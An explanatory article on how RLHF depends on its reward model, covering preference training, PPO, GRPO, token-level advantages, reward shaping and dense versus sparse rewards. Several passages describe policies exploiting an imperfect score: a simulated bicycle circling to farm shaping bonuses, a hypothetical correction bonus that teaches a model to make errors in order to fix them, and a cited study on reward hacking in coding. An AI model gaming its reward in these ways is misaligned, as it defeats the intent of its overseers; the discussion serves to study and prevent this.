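# Dependence on the reward model in RLHF: token-level rewards and the effects of a weak reward model

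## How RLHF uses a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers people prefer. People compare answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Researchers first tried the method on simulated robots and Atari games and later applied it to text summarization. In 2022 OpenAI used it to train GPT-3, which continued whatever text it received, to follow instructions, and called the result InstructGPT.

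The language model that RLHF produces depends heavily on the reward model. A reward model usually gives one score to a whole answer, which provides little information about which words raised or lowered the score. The score is also only a prediction of what people would prefer, and training moves the language model towards answers that score well, even when the score is wrong.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) documents InstructGPT in detail, and most later accounts of RLHF still follow the same steps.

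### Tokens and the policy

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The software draws one token, appends it and runs the model again, until the model produces a special token that ends the answer. In the vocabulary of reinforcement learning, the rule for choosing the next token is the policy, written π. The probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities of its T tokens:

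π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(y_T | x, y₁ … y_T−1)

Training can therefore make an answer more likely only by making its tokens more likely, given the text before them. In most reinforcement learning, the environment's response to each action is also unknown. Sun (2023) points out in *Reinforcement Learning in the Era of LLMs* that in RLHF this response is known exactly, because each action just adds one token to the existing text. The quality of the finished text remains unknown.

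### Demonstrations, then comparisons

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict the next token on a large body of text. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote answers to about 13,000 training prompts.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or creativity there is no single correct answer to copy. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), the move to preference data happened because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36. The contractors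 agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

Liu and colleagues take an example pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback on many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking the latest sources. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. For this pair, the reward model can learn only from that choice, because the data doesn't record whether the person cared about the correct name, the fuller sentence or the caution at the end.

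### Training the reward model

To build a reward model, engineers usually replace the final layer of a language model, which produces token probabilities, with a layer that outputs one number. This number is r(x, y), the score of answer y to prompt x. In a common design, it is a weighted sum of the values that the last remaining layer computes at the answer's final token (4,096 values in a model such as LLaMA 7B).

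Training then relies on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt,

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reward model gives the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The sigmoid of the difference, 1.5, is about 0.82, so the model predicts an 82% chance that a person prefers the Ramaphosa answer. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the person's actual choice. It is 0.20 if the person chose the Ramaphosa answer and 1.70 if they chose the Zuma answer. Reducing this loss over many pairs raises the scores of preferred answers and lowers those of rejected ones, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong.

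Preference pairs determine only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the scale has no natural zero. Scores of 102.0 and 100.5 give the same 82% probability that the first answer is preferred as any other pair 1.5 points apart. OpenAI set the zero by shifting all scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

The trained reward model supplies a proxy reward, which the policy is trained to increase. The true reward reflects what people actually want from an answer. Nobody can compute it, so experiments often use a large, fixed reward model in its place. Part of the gap between the two rewards is documented for InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to prioritize helpfulness when labelling training data, but to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, "since this is what we really care about". The contractors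 also had to guess what users meant, because they hadn't written most of the prompts themselves. Even a reward model that predicted the contractors' judgments perfectly would therefore have been a proxy.

### Reinforcement learning against the score

In the last stage the policy answers prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The objective is the expected score minus a penalty:

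maximize E[ r(x, y) ] − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over the prompts and the answers the policy writes. The reference policy, π_ref, is typically a frozen copy of the model after supervised fine-tuning. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from π_ref by averaging log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over the policy's own answers. The coefficient β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. OpenAI used 0.02, so an answer 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference loses 0.02 × ln 100, or about 0.09 points. The penalty is there because the score is imperfect, and a policy that moves far from the reference may come to exploit the score's weaknesses.

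The algorithms for this stage differ mainly in what they compare an answer's score with. PPO (proximal policy optimization), which OpenAI chose, trains an extra network called the critic to predict the final score from a partly written answer. It weights each token's update by how much better or worse the answer turned out than the critic predicted, and limits the size of each update. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) has no critic; it samples several answers to a prompt and compares each score with the average of the others. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) subtracts the whole group's average score from each answer's score, divides by the group's standard deviation, and applies the result equally to every token in the answer. Methods without a critic omit it largely to save memory and computation. The critic has to be about as large as the policy, which roughly doubles both, according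 to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026).

A system can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Why people cannot do the scoring

Ideally, people would score every answer. Sun describes RLHF in that form and treats the reward model as a substitute for human feedback, which costs too much. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning did not need far more answers than people could read. A run scored about 256,000 answers, and contractors had already ranked a similar number to train the reward model. They ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,207 prompts, or between 133,000 and 299,000 in total.

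People could not have supplied fresh scores at the right moment. The policy generated the 256,000 answers in about 500 batches of 512 and was updated after each batch. Contractors would have had to grade 512 new answers before each update, then start again for the next model size or setting of β. OpenAI instead trained one reward model and used it for policies of all three sizes.

Runs have since grown. Olmo 3 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, and its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), gives the settings for two versions of its reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think:

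| Run | Updates | Answers per update | Total answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | about 500 | 512 | about 256,000 |
| Olmo 3 Think 7B | 1,400 | 64 prompts × 8 = 512 | 716,800 |
| Olmo 3 Think 32B | 750 | 128 prompts × 8 = 1,024 | 768,000 |

The developers later continued the 32B run to 2,300 updates, and performance had still not levelled off. The answers have also become much longer, averaging more than 10,000 tokens for the reasoning models. If a person needed half an hour to read and grade each one, a full-time staff of 40 would take over four years to grade the 7B run. With its newer software, the Olmo team repeated that run in six days, or one batch of 512 answers about every six minutes. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used to develop Olmo 3, found that generating the answers took up most of the time and energy in this stage.

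### Where the score enters

PPO works with a reward for every token, while the reward model supplies one number per answer. The usual solution gives the whole number to the last token. Shen and colleagues write it out as follows:

- last token: r(x, y) − β × log(π / π_ref)
- every earlier token: −β × log(π / π_ref)

Here π and π_ref stand for the probabilities that the current policy and the reference policy give to that token. Take a short answer with a score of 2.0 and β at 0.02, again with invented log ratios:

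| Token | Log ratio | KL term | Score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril | 0.5 | −0.010 | none | −0.010 |
| Ramaphosa | 1.0 | −0.020 | none | −0.020 |
| full stop | −0.2 | +0.004 | none | +0.004 |
| end of answer | 0.1 | −0.002 | 2.0 | 1.998 |

The two tokens of the name make the answer correct, but they receive slightly negative rewards, while the end marker receives almost all of the reward. The literature calls this a sparse reward. The KL term applies to every token, but it compares the policy with the reference model and doesn't measure the quality of the answer.

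The score still affects the earlier tokens, because the update for each token depends on all the rewards that follow it. Rewards are usually not discounted for distance, so the full 2.0 counts towards each of the four tokens. PPO uses the critic's predictions to give the tokens different weights (their advantages), while GRPO gives them all the same weight.

### What depends on the reward model

During reinforcement learning, every distinction between good and bad answers comes from the reward model, so its scores determine which answers become more likely and by how much. The critic learns to predict these scores and therefore learns their errors too. In InstructGPT, the critic also started from the reward model's weights. Ouyang and colleagues used reward-model scores to choose among versions of the supervised model as well, although supervised training doesn't require a reward model.

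How strong the dependence can become follows from the objective. An exact solution would be the policy

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

in which Z(x) merely makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only r separates this policy from the reference. With β at 0.02, a mistake of 0.1 in favour of one answer multiplies its odds against a rival by e⁵, or about 148. An actual run need not reach the exact solution, but the objective pulls it in that direction.

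Much of the procedure would run the same way with any scorer. Pretraining and the writing of demonstrations come earlier, and the choice of prompts, the sampling of answers, PPO's limit on update size and the KL term do not use the score. OpenAI also mixed ordinary next-token training, which does not involve the reward model, into the last stage because reinforcement learning had lowered results on some standard language tests. These elements can restrain the policy, but they cannot correct a mistaken score. The reward model also scores only the answers it receives, so an excellent answer that the policy never samples has no influence on training.

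### Learned reward models in 2026

Openly documented training now mostly doesn't use a learned reward model when software can check the answer, an approach called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), which describes the training of Olmo 3's predecessor OLMo 2, defines it as replacing the reward model with a fixed, rule-based check that passes or fails an answer. In Olmo 3, the math check compares the result with a reference answer, the code check runs test cases, and the instruction-following check tests whether the answer meets each stated constraint.

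These three kinds of task make up about four fifths of the 104,869 prompts in the reinforcement learning data for Olmo 3 Think. The rest is general chat, where no rule can decide whether an answer is good. Olmo 3 uses another language model, Qwen3 32B, to grade those answers according to written instructions, sometimes against a reference answer. This judge is not a reward model in the strict sense, since it was not trained on preference pairs for this job, but it plays the same role because the score from a fallible model becomes the training target. Olmo 3 also drops the KL penalty.

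Preference pairs remain common. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the training stages of three open model families, OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and all three use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model. The pairs can come from models instead of people. For Olmo 3 Think, the preferred answer came from a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected one from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion, on the assumption that the larger model reasons better.

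Learned reward models are still used mainly where quality is a matter of preference and there is no way to check the output. Liu and colleagues still present a reward model followed by policy optimization as the standard framework for aligning language models with human values, and Shen and colleagues describe GRPO as able to take its scores from either a verifier or a reward model. Reward models also have smaller uses, such as in the 7B and 13B versions of OLMo 2, whose final-stage rewards came from rules but whose critics were initialized from a reward model. It is harder to establish how much the big commercial developers still rely on reward models, because those companies publish much less about their training.

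Automatic checks make a wrong score less likely, at least where the reference answers and test cases are sound. But like a reward model, they still return a single score after the last token. In Olmo 3's reasoning models, that score covers more than 10,000 tokens on average.

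## What a reward for a single token would mean

The per-token rewards that PPO normally uses do not show which words contributed to the score. A more informative number for each token could be what reinforcement learning calls a reward, return, value or advantage, and these can differ in size and even in sign for the same token.

### Reward, return, value and advantage

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat text generation as a sequence of decisions. The state s is the text so far, including the prompt, and choosing the next token y produces the new state s′. At each such step:

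- The reward r is the number that training attaches to the step itself.
- The return is the sum of the rewards from this token to the end of the answer.
- The value V(s) is the expected return from the text s, averaged over the ways the policy might finish it.
- The advantage A(s, y) is the expected return after choosing y, minus V(s).

Because each token leads to exactly one new state, the advantage has a simple formula:

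A(s, y) = r + V(s′) − V(s)

Suppose someone asks for the capital of Australia, and the policy answers that it is Canberra, the country's largest city. Canberra is the capital, but Sydney is the largest city. The reward model gives this answer a reward of 0.1. To keep the example short, we treat each part of the answer as one token and leave out the KL terms. All the numbers are invented.

| Token | Value before | Value after | Reward | Return | Advantage |
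|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.3 |
| "the largest city" | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| end of answer | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The reward is positive only for the end marker. The return is 0.1 everywhere because every token comes before the score. The value describes all the text up to a given point, so the value at "Canberra" also reflects everything before it. After the last token, the value is 0 because no reward remains. Only the advantage distinguishes the correct name from the false claim. The three advantages add up to −0.4, which is the final score of 0.1 minus the 0.5 expected at the start.

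*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) explains why training should use the advantage. Weighting an update by the advantage makes an action more likely exactly when the action is better than the policy's average choice. This weighting also gives almost the lowest possible variance, so the updates depend little on which answers the policy happened to sample.

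A token's advantage measures how much better it is than the policy's average, so a correct token has a smaller advantage when the policy already chooses it more often. The starting value of 0.5 would arise if the policy named Canberra half the time, with an expected score of 0.8, and Sydney the other half, with an expected score of 0.2. If the policy named Canberra 99% of the time, the starting value would be 0.794, and the advantage of "Canberra" would shrink from 0.3 to 0.006, leaving the policy almost nothing to learn from the word even though it would be just as correct.

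*RED* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a method for splitting a final score among tokens. Its example is an answer to the question of whether Walt Disney originally created Mickey Mouse. The answer starts with "Yes", which the researchers call the most crucial token, and they object that it receives a reward of zero. Its advantage could also be close to zero if the policy nearly always says "Yes" to that question. Whether "Yes" should get a large number depends on whether the number is meant to explain the score or to change the policy.

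### The same token under different policies

The value of 0.2 after the false claim is the expected score under one particular policy. Suppose an answer that later corrects the claim scores 0.7, and one that leaves it uncorrected scores 0.1. A policy that corrects the claim one time in six has an expected score of 0.2, while one that corrects it five times in six has an expected score of 0.6.

With the second policy, the value after "Canberra" is also slightly higher, because some continuations contain the claim. If one in twenty does, the value is 0.82 instead of 0.80. The false claim then lowers the value by 0.22 instead of 0.60, while ending the answer without a correction lowers it by 0.50 instead of 0.10. A token's worth therefore depends on the policy, since the text and its final score are the same in both cases, but most of the drop now comes from leaving the mistake uncorrected rather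 than from making it.

Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, likewise argues that a final score predicted from part of an answer captures the expected outcome after continuation, "not intrinsic prefix quality". When a model learns these predictions from a fixed dataset, the continuations are the ones in the data, but during reinforcement learning they come from the policy and change as it does. Predictions learned for one policy could therefore be inaccurate for another, or for the same policy later in training. The problem may often be mild, since in Nikulkov's experiments accuracy on partial answers was no more sensitive to the change in continuations than accuracy on complete ones.

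### Why preferences between answers do not determine token rewards

Preference data might seem to offer a way around this, since people's choices do not depend on the policy. If a token-level reward function lay behind those choices, enough data might reveal it. Rafailov and colleagues write the Bradley–Terry model for that case:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(sum of token rewards in A − sum of token rewards in B)

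The formula uses only the sum of each answer's token rewards. Suppose answer A has three tokens with rewards (0, 0, 1), and the rewards in answer B add up to 0. The model predicts a 73% chance that a person prefers A. The prediction is the same if A's rewards are (5, −4, 0). The last token, which earned the whole reward before, is now irrelevant, while the first is excellent and the second is terrible.

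A short proof extends this to every answer at once. Take any token-level reward function R, and choose any function Φ that assigns a number to each text, as long as it assigns 0 to the prompt alone and to every finished answer. Define a new reward function:

R′ = R + Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

When we add up the new rewards in an answer, the Φ of each partial text is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. Only the Φ of the prompt and of the finished answer remain, and both are 0. Every answer therefore has the same total under R′ as under R, so the predicted probability for every pair is unchanged, and R′ fits any dataset exactly as well as R. In the example, Φ is 5 after the first token and 1 after the second.

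If two reward functions produce the same preferences, no amount of preference data can distinguish them (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, 2022).

For text, the reverse also holds. If R and R′ give every finished answer the same total, some Φ turns R into R′, namely the sum of R′ − R over the tokens written so far. Each text can be built token by token in only one way, so this sum depends only on the text, and it is 0 at the start and the end. Perfect preference data would therefore determine the total for each answer, up to a constant for each prompt, but any division of that total among the tokens would fit the data equally well.

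Advantages are one of the divisions that fit the preferences. *TIS-DPO* (2024) proves that advantages can replace the rewards in the Bradley–Terry formula. An answer's advantages add up to its total reward minus the value of the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The proof holds for the advantages of any policy. Advantages computed for the policy that rarely corrects itself assign blame differently from those computed for the policy that usually does, but both predict the same preferences between finished answers.

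Comparisons between parts of answers would provide more information. But Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that people find unfinished answers hard to compare, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons. The paper therefore assumes that if one answer beats another, each opening part of the winner also beats the corresponding part of the loser. *TokenRatio* (2026) makes a similar assumption about the next token at every step. These assumptions can mislabel good text. If the answer about Canberra loses because of its false claim, the correct name at its beginning counts as part of the loser too.

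With unlimited data, such errors average out, and Rashid and colleagues prove that the score for a partial answer then reflects how likely it is to become a winning answer in the dataset. This is a kind of value in which the dataset's writers, rather than the policy, complete the answer.

An ordinary reward model will also score a partial answer, but using these scores directly is unreliable. Rashid and colleagues prove that training on complete answers does not constrain the scores for partial answers. A reward model could give every partial answer 0 and every complete answer the right score, and still have the lowest possible training loss.

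Nikulkov trained seven ordinary reward models, built on language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models picked the preferred answer in 84% to 94% of pairs when given both answers in full, but in only 48% to 60% when given the first half of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A reward model trained to act as a value function reached 88.9% on the same half-answers, so these contained much more information than the ordinary models used.

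### Potential-based shaping

Researchers have long added extra rewards to guide a learner towards a distant goal, a practice called reward shaping. However, the learner may pursue the extra rewards instead of the goal. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a university lecture (Klassen, 2016), illustrates this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and earns 100 at its destination. If the designer adds 3 points for each step in the right direction, a step forward earns 2 and a step back costs 1. The bicycle then gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it can repeat this forever. The lecture also cites a real experiment from 1998, in which a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres because the designers had not penalized riding away from the goal.

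Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to avoid this. The designer assigns each state a number, its potential Φ, and rewards each step by the change in potential, Φ(s′) − Φ(s). The bicycle then loses the 3 points it gained by going forward when it steps back, so a round trip earns nothing extra. Ng and colleagues proved that this kind of shaping preserves the optimal policy.

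The extra terms are the same ones that made token rewards impossible to identify from preferences. That ambiguity is harmless here because the terms cancel in the total. Exact advantages do not change either. An advantage is the expected return after a token minus the value before it, and for any policy, shaping lowers both by Φ(s).

*Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives two conditions for the cancellation: the potential must be zero in the final state, and shaping must use the same discount as the return. For example, a bonus of 0.1 for every polite phrase, simply added to the reward, would favour answers that pile up polite phrases. Used as a potential, the bonus would still add 0.1 for each phrase, but subtract the total at the last token. Without that subtraction, it would again favour polite phrases.

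Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: without more knowledge of the environment, any other change to the rewards, apart from multiplying them all by a positive factor, may make a worse policy optimal. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) later strengthened these results. In RLHF, the KL penalty makes the condition stricter because the exact solution to the objective depends on the total score of every answer, including poor ones. For a fixed β, the solution therefore stays the same only if the added rewards change the total scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount.

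The value function V is a useful potential. With Φ = V, the shaped reward is r + V(s′) − V(s), which is the formula for the advantage. The rewards in the Canberra example change from (0, 0, 0.1) to (+0.3, −0.6, −0.1). Both sequences lead to the same optimal policy, but the second rewards the correct name and penalizes the false claim immediately. Klassen notes that with this potential, the optimal value of every state would be zero, which would make learning easy.

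Nobody knows the exact value in advance, so designers have to estimate it. In one of the grid worlds that Klassen describes, the agent loses 1 point per move and goes in the intended direction at least 80% of the time. Dividing the distance to the goal by 0.8 gives a rough estimate of how many more points the agent will lose before reaching it.

Shaping can speed up learning, but it cannot improve the learner's goal. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner given shaping rewards makes the same updates as a learner that gets none but starts with suitably chosen estimates of how good each action is. If the final score is wrong, dense rewards derived from it through shaping will train the policy towards the same wrong target.

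*What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applied shaping to whole turns in a conversation. Two agents had to agree on a plan, and the reward came only at the end. After each turn, the researchers asked the model what plan it would record if the conversation stopped there, and a program checked the plan. A workable plan raised the potential by 0.25, and by a further 0.10 if it fitted a private fact that differed between two versions of the scenario. The researchers subtracted these amounts from the reward on the last turn.

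PPO with shaping succeeded in 68 of 240 test tasks, compared with 60 for ordinary PPO and 49 for the untrained model. The result favours shaping, but the eight-task difference is small. The potential also used extra checks during the conversation that ordinary PPO did not have.

### How PPO spreads one score over the tokens

PPO uses an estimated value in much the same way, namely the prediction of its critic, also called the value model. At each token, PPO calculates the temporal-difference error, or how much the prediction changed once any reward is included:

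δ = r + V(s′) − V(s)

If the critic were exact, δ would be the advantage. A real critic makes mistakes, so PPO usually combines the errors at this token and later ones. The method that Schulman and colleagues developed is called generalized advantage estimation (GAE). Without discounting, it is

Â₁ = δ₁ + λδ₂ + λ²δ₃ + …

for the first token, and likewise for each later one. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. At 0, the estimate uses only the change at the current token. At 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, and the estimate is the actual return minus the value predicted before the token.

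The following table shows GAE applied to the Canberra answer with two critics. The first critic's predictions are exact. The second still predicts 0.8 after the false claim.

| Token | Exact, λ = 0 | Exact, λ = 0.95 | Exact, λ = 1 | Flawed, λ = 0 | Flawed, λ = 0.95 | Flawed, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | +0.30 | −0.36 | −0.40 | +0.30 | −0.33 | −0.40 |
| "the largest city" | −0.60 | −0.70 | −0.70 | 0.00 | −0.67 | −0.70 |
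| end of answer | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.10 | −0.70 | −0.70 | −0.70 |

With λ at 0, an exact critic gives each token its true advantage, but the flawed critic penalizes the end marker instead of the false claim. Repeating this with more answers would not help as long as the critic kept making the same mistake.

When λ is 1, the false claim gets −0.70 from either critic, but "Canberra" gets −0.40 because of a later mistake. More answers help here, because the average return across all the continuations after "Canberra" is 0.8, which makes the average estimate the correct +0.3. Schulman and colleagues describe the choice of λ as a compromise between bias, which comes from the critic's errors, and variance, which comes from chance differences between continuations.

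They also describe GAE as a form of shaping that uses the critic's prediction as the potential and then discounts later shaped rewards by λ. At λ = 1, the potential cancels, so even a poor critic causes no systematic error. Below 1, the cancellation is incomplete, and the critic's errors affect the update.

This matters more in long answers. With λ at 0.95, an error 100 tokens later counts for only 0.6% of its size, so if the final score differs from the critic's prediction, the difference has little direct effect on tokens far from the end. The signal for those tokens depends on the critic having learned to predict the score early in the answer. Shen and colleagues note that several RLHF implementations also include a discount slightly below 1 in this calculation to reduce variance, but don't discount the final reward itself.

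A sparse reward can thus give every token a different training signal. Under GRPO, by contrast, all three tokens in the Canberra answer would get the same signal. If the group's average score were 0.5, that signal would be −0.4 before division by the standard deviation.

### Three difficult cases

Some qualities of an answer do not belong to any particular word. Suppose someone asks how to clean a bathroom with bleach, and the answer leaves out the warning not to mix bleach with ammonia. An answer scores 0.9 with the warning and 0.4 without. If the policy includes the warning 60% of the time, the value at the start is 0.70. If the policy has finished the instructions without giving the warning, but still adds it at the end 30% of the time, the value is now 0.55. The value falls by 0.15 over the tokens where the warning might have appeared, and by another 0.15 at the end marker, which removes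 the last chance to add it.

If the policy never gives the warning, the value stays at 0.4 throughout the answer, and no token gets a negative advantage for the omission. The answer is just as incomplete, but advantages measure only differences from what the policy usually does. To correct this, training would have to sample an answer with the warning, which would then get an advantage of about +0.5.

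A joke raises a different problem, because its words are funny only in combination. In "I used to be a banker, but I lost interest", the last word would not be funny if "banker" were replaced with "plumber". A token's reward can take this into account, since it depends on all the preceding text, but how credit is divided among the tokens still varies with the policy.

Suppose the joke scores 1.0 if it ends with "interest" and 0.2 otherwise. If a policy picks "interest" 10% of the time, the value before that word is 0.28, and the word gets a credit of +0.72. If a policy picks it 95% of the time, the value before it is 0.96, and the word gets +0.04, so most of the credit moves to the setup. These credits show where the expected score rose for a particular policy, not which word made the joke funny.

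When an answer corrects its own mistake, value can fall and then recover. Nikulkov gives the example of an answer to a request for the first ten Fibonacci numbers, where each number is the sum of the previous two. The answer had 10 in place of 8 but continued correctly with 13, 21 and 34. The scores from a reward model trained to act as a value function dropped sharply at the 10 and partly recovered afterwards. This is one example from one model, but it fits the definition. After the 10, the list might have continued with 15 and 25, and each correct number made such a continuation less likely.

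Exact advantages prevent a policy from gaining from this recovery by making mistakes and then correcting them. For the policy that rarely corrects itself, calling Canberra the largest city lowers the expected score by 0.6, and a correction raises it by 0.5, to 0.7. The expected score ends up 0.1 lower than if the policy had left the claim out. A separate bonus of 0.5 for every correction would turn that loss into a gain of 0.4, and the policy would learn to make mistakes in order to correct them.

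## Whether one score per answer is too little

Many researchers think that a single score per answer makes learning needlessly slow, and they propose a dense reward, which arrives at many points within the answer. Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, gives the usual reason: it is hard to tell from a single score at the end which tokens improved the result and which harmed it. The full argument runs as follows:

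1. One score carries little information about the many choices in an answer.
2. The noise in that score reaches the update for every token.
3. A reward for each token would remove the noise.
4. Training would therefore need fewer answers.

### How noisy one score can be

Suppose an answer consists of T independent choices. Each is worth +1 or −1 with equal probability, and training sees only the sum S. A simple way to estimate the effect of one choice, a, is to multiply it by the sum:

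a × S = a² + a × (sum of the other choices) = 1 + noise

The noise averages 0, so the estimate is right on average, but each of the other T − 1 choices adds 1 to the estimate's variance, for a total of T − 1. Over n answers, the standard error (the typical error of the average) is √((T − 1) / n). With 100 choices, a standard error of 0.1 requires 99 / 0.01 = 9,900 answers. If each choice had its own correct reward, the estimate would be a × a = 1 every time, so one answer would be enough to measure the effect exactly.

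The example supports the argument, although learning could start well before the 9,900th answer. Each answer contributes to the estimates for all 100 choices, and an update mainly needs to point in the right direction. After 400 answers, the standard error is about 0.5, and the estimate for a given choice has the right sign about 98% of the time.

Much of the noise also comes from the method of estimation. Multiplying by the sum ignores the other choices, although the learner has access to them. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the 100 choices, then 100 sufficiently varied answers give 100 equations that can be solved for the 100 unknown weights. A perfect critic would remove the noise too, because with λ at 0, PPO's advantage for each choice would be that choice's own value. The sums therefore contain far more information than the simple estimate uses. However, real scores contain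 errors, and the learner has no list of the 100 choices that matter.

### What changes with a pretrained model

A pretrained model already favors some tokens over others. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (Singh, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the policy's entropy, which measures its uncertainty, was about 0.2 early in some training runs on math problems. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 0.69 in nats, the usual unit.

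Settled choices add no noise, and the policy has nothing to learn about them. If 90 of the 100 choices are settled, the variance falls from 99 to 9, so 900 answers give the same precision as 9,900 did. This reduction in answers depends on the uncertainty being uneven. If the policy instead chose one option with 95% probability at each of the 100 choices, the noise would fall, but the alternatives would also appear less often, and the two effects would cancel.

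The choices are not independent either. Once an answer starts on one way to solve a problem, many of the later tokens follow from it, so the answer contains fewer real decisions than tokens. The policy also does not learn each decision separately, because the same parameters produce all its tokens. An update that makes a bleach warning more likely in one answer may therefore make it more likely in others. For both reasons, a single score is more useful than the example suggests.

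The correct reward for a single choice is also harder to define in a real answer than in the example. Every choice in the example has a fixed value, but a token's advantage in a real answer changes with the policy and has to be estimated from human labels for each step, extra sampling or a critic. The estimate adds its own errors and requires more labeling or computation, which may outweigh the benefit of reducing noise.

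### Late rewards and rare rewards

A reward can be sparse because it arrives late or because few answers receive it. Vastola and Rajan (2026), in *Spatial But Not Temporal Reward Sparsity Drives Slow Policy Learning*, studied the two effects separately in a model simple enough to solve exactly. An agent makes a series of movements and gets most of its reward only if it ends up close to a target. Learning time grew exponentially with the number of spatial dimensions and with the agent's initial distance from the target, both of which make success rarer. It did not grow with the number of movements. The late reward only added a final phase, in which the agent already reached the target and learned to take a straighter path.

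The equations describe the average update over a very large number of attempts, so they leave out the sampling noise that grew with T in the example. The result therefore does not answer the noise argument, but the equations do show that rare success would be a serious obstacle even without noise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning after pretraining, describes a 14-billion-parameter model being trained to fix bugs from SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems. After 146 steps, only about 5% of its attempts passed any test, and its average reward had not improved. In nearly every group, all the attempts failed, so those groups gave the model no differences in score to learn from.

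A more finely graded score for the whole answer can help here, even without token-level rewards. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), a program checked whether generated code met a list of formal conditions. On code generation, the policy reached 71.0% when it was rewarded only for meeting all the conditions, and 93.5% when the reward also reflected how many each attempt met. On a second task, repairing annotations, the results were much closer, at 75.2% and 76.7%. A learned reward model already gives graded scores, so it should be unusual in RLHF for every answer in a group to get the same score.

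Partial credit does not always help, and it can slow learning or make it unstable. *CodeLift* (2026) reports that rewarding the share of tests passed distinguished between partly correct programs, but that training collapsed early. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) compared all-or-nothing and proportional rewards for Qwen3-4B on coding problems. They found no clear difference, except that the proportional reward led to slightly better final performance.

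### A theorem about outcome rewards

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) proved in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that learning from total rewards is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, "up to polynomial factors in horizon", where the horizon is the number of steps.

Their method resembles solving the 100 equations. The learner has n recorded sequences of actions, each with its total reward, and a set R of candidate step-reward functions that includes the true one. It picks the candidate whose sums fit the recorded totals best. With probability at least 1 − δ, the candidate's error in predicting the expected total reward of any policy is at most a constant times

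H^(3/2) × √( C × log(|R| / δ) / n )

Here |R| is the number of candidates, and C measures how well the data cover the policy in question. C is the largest ratio, over all states and actions, of how often that policy takes the action in that state to how often the policy that produced the data does. For example, the data might come from a policy that picks one of two options at random at each of 20 steps, while the policy being evaluated always picks the first. If the state records only the step number, the ratio for the first option is 2 at every step, so C is 2. The ratio for the complete sequence is 2²⁰, or about a million. Earlier analyses often depended on the ratio for complete sequences, and the main advance of Jia and colleagues was to show that the ratio for single steps is enough.

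The proof relies on different histories passing through the same states. This limits how far errors in the fitted step rewards can cancel in the recorded sequences but add up in new ones. If the error before a shared state varied widely from one history to another, the errors in the totals would vary widely too, and the fitted rewards would match the data badly. The learner only needs a division of the total among the steps that predicts the totals of other policies, even if it isn't the true division.

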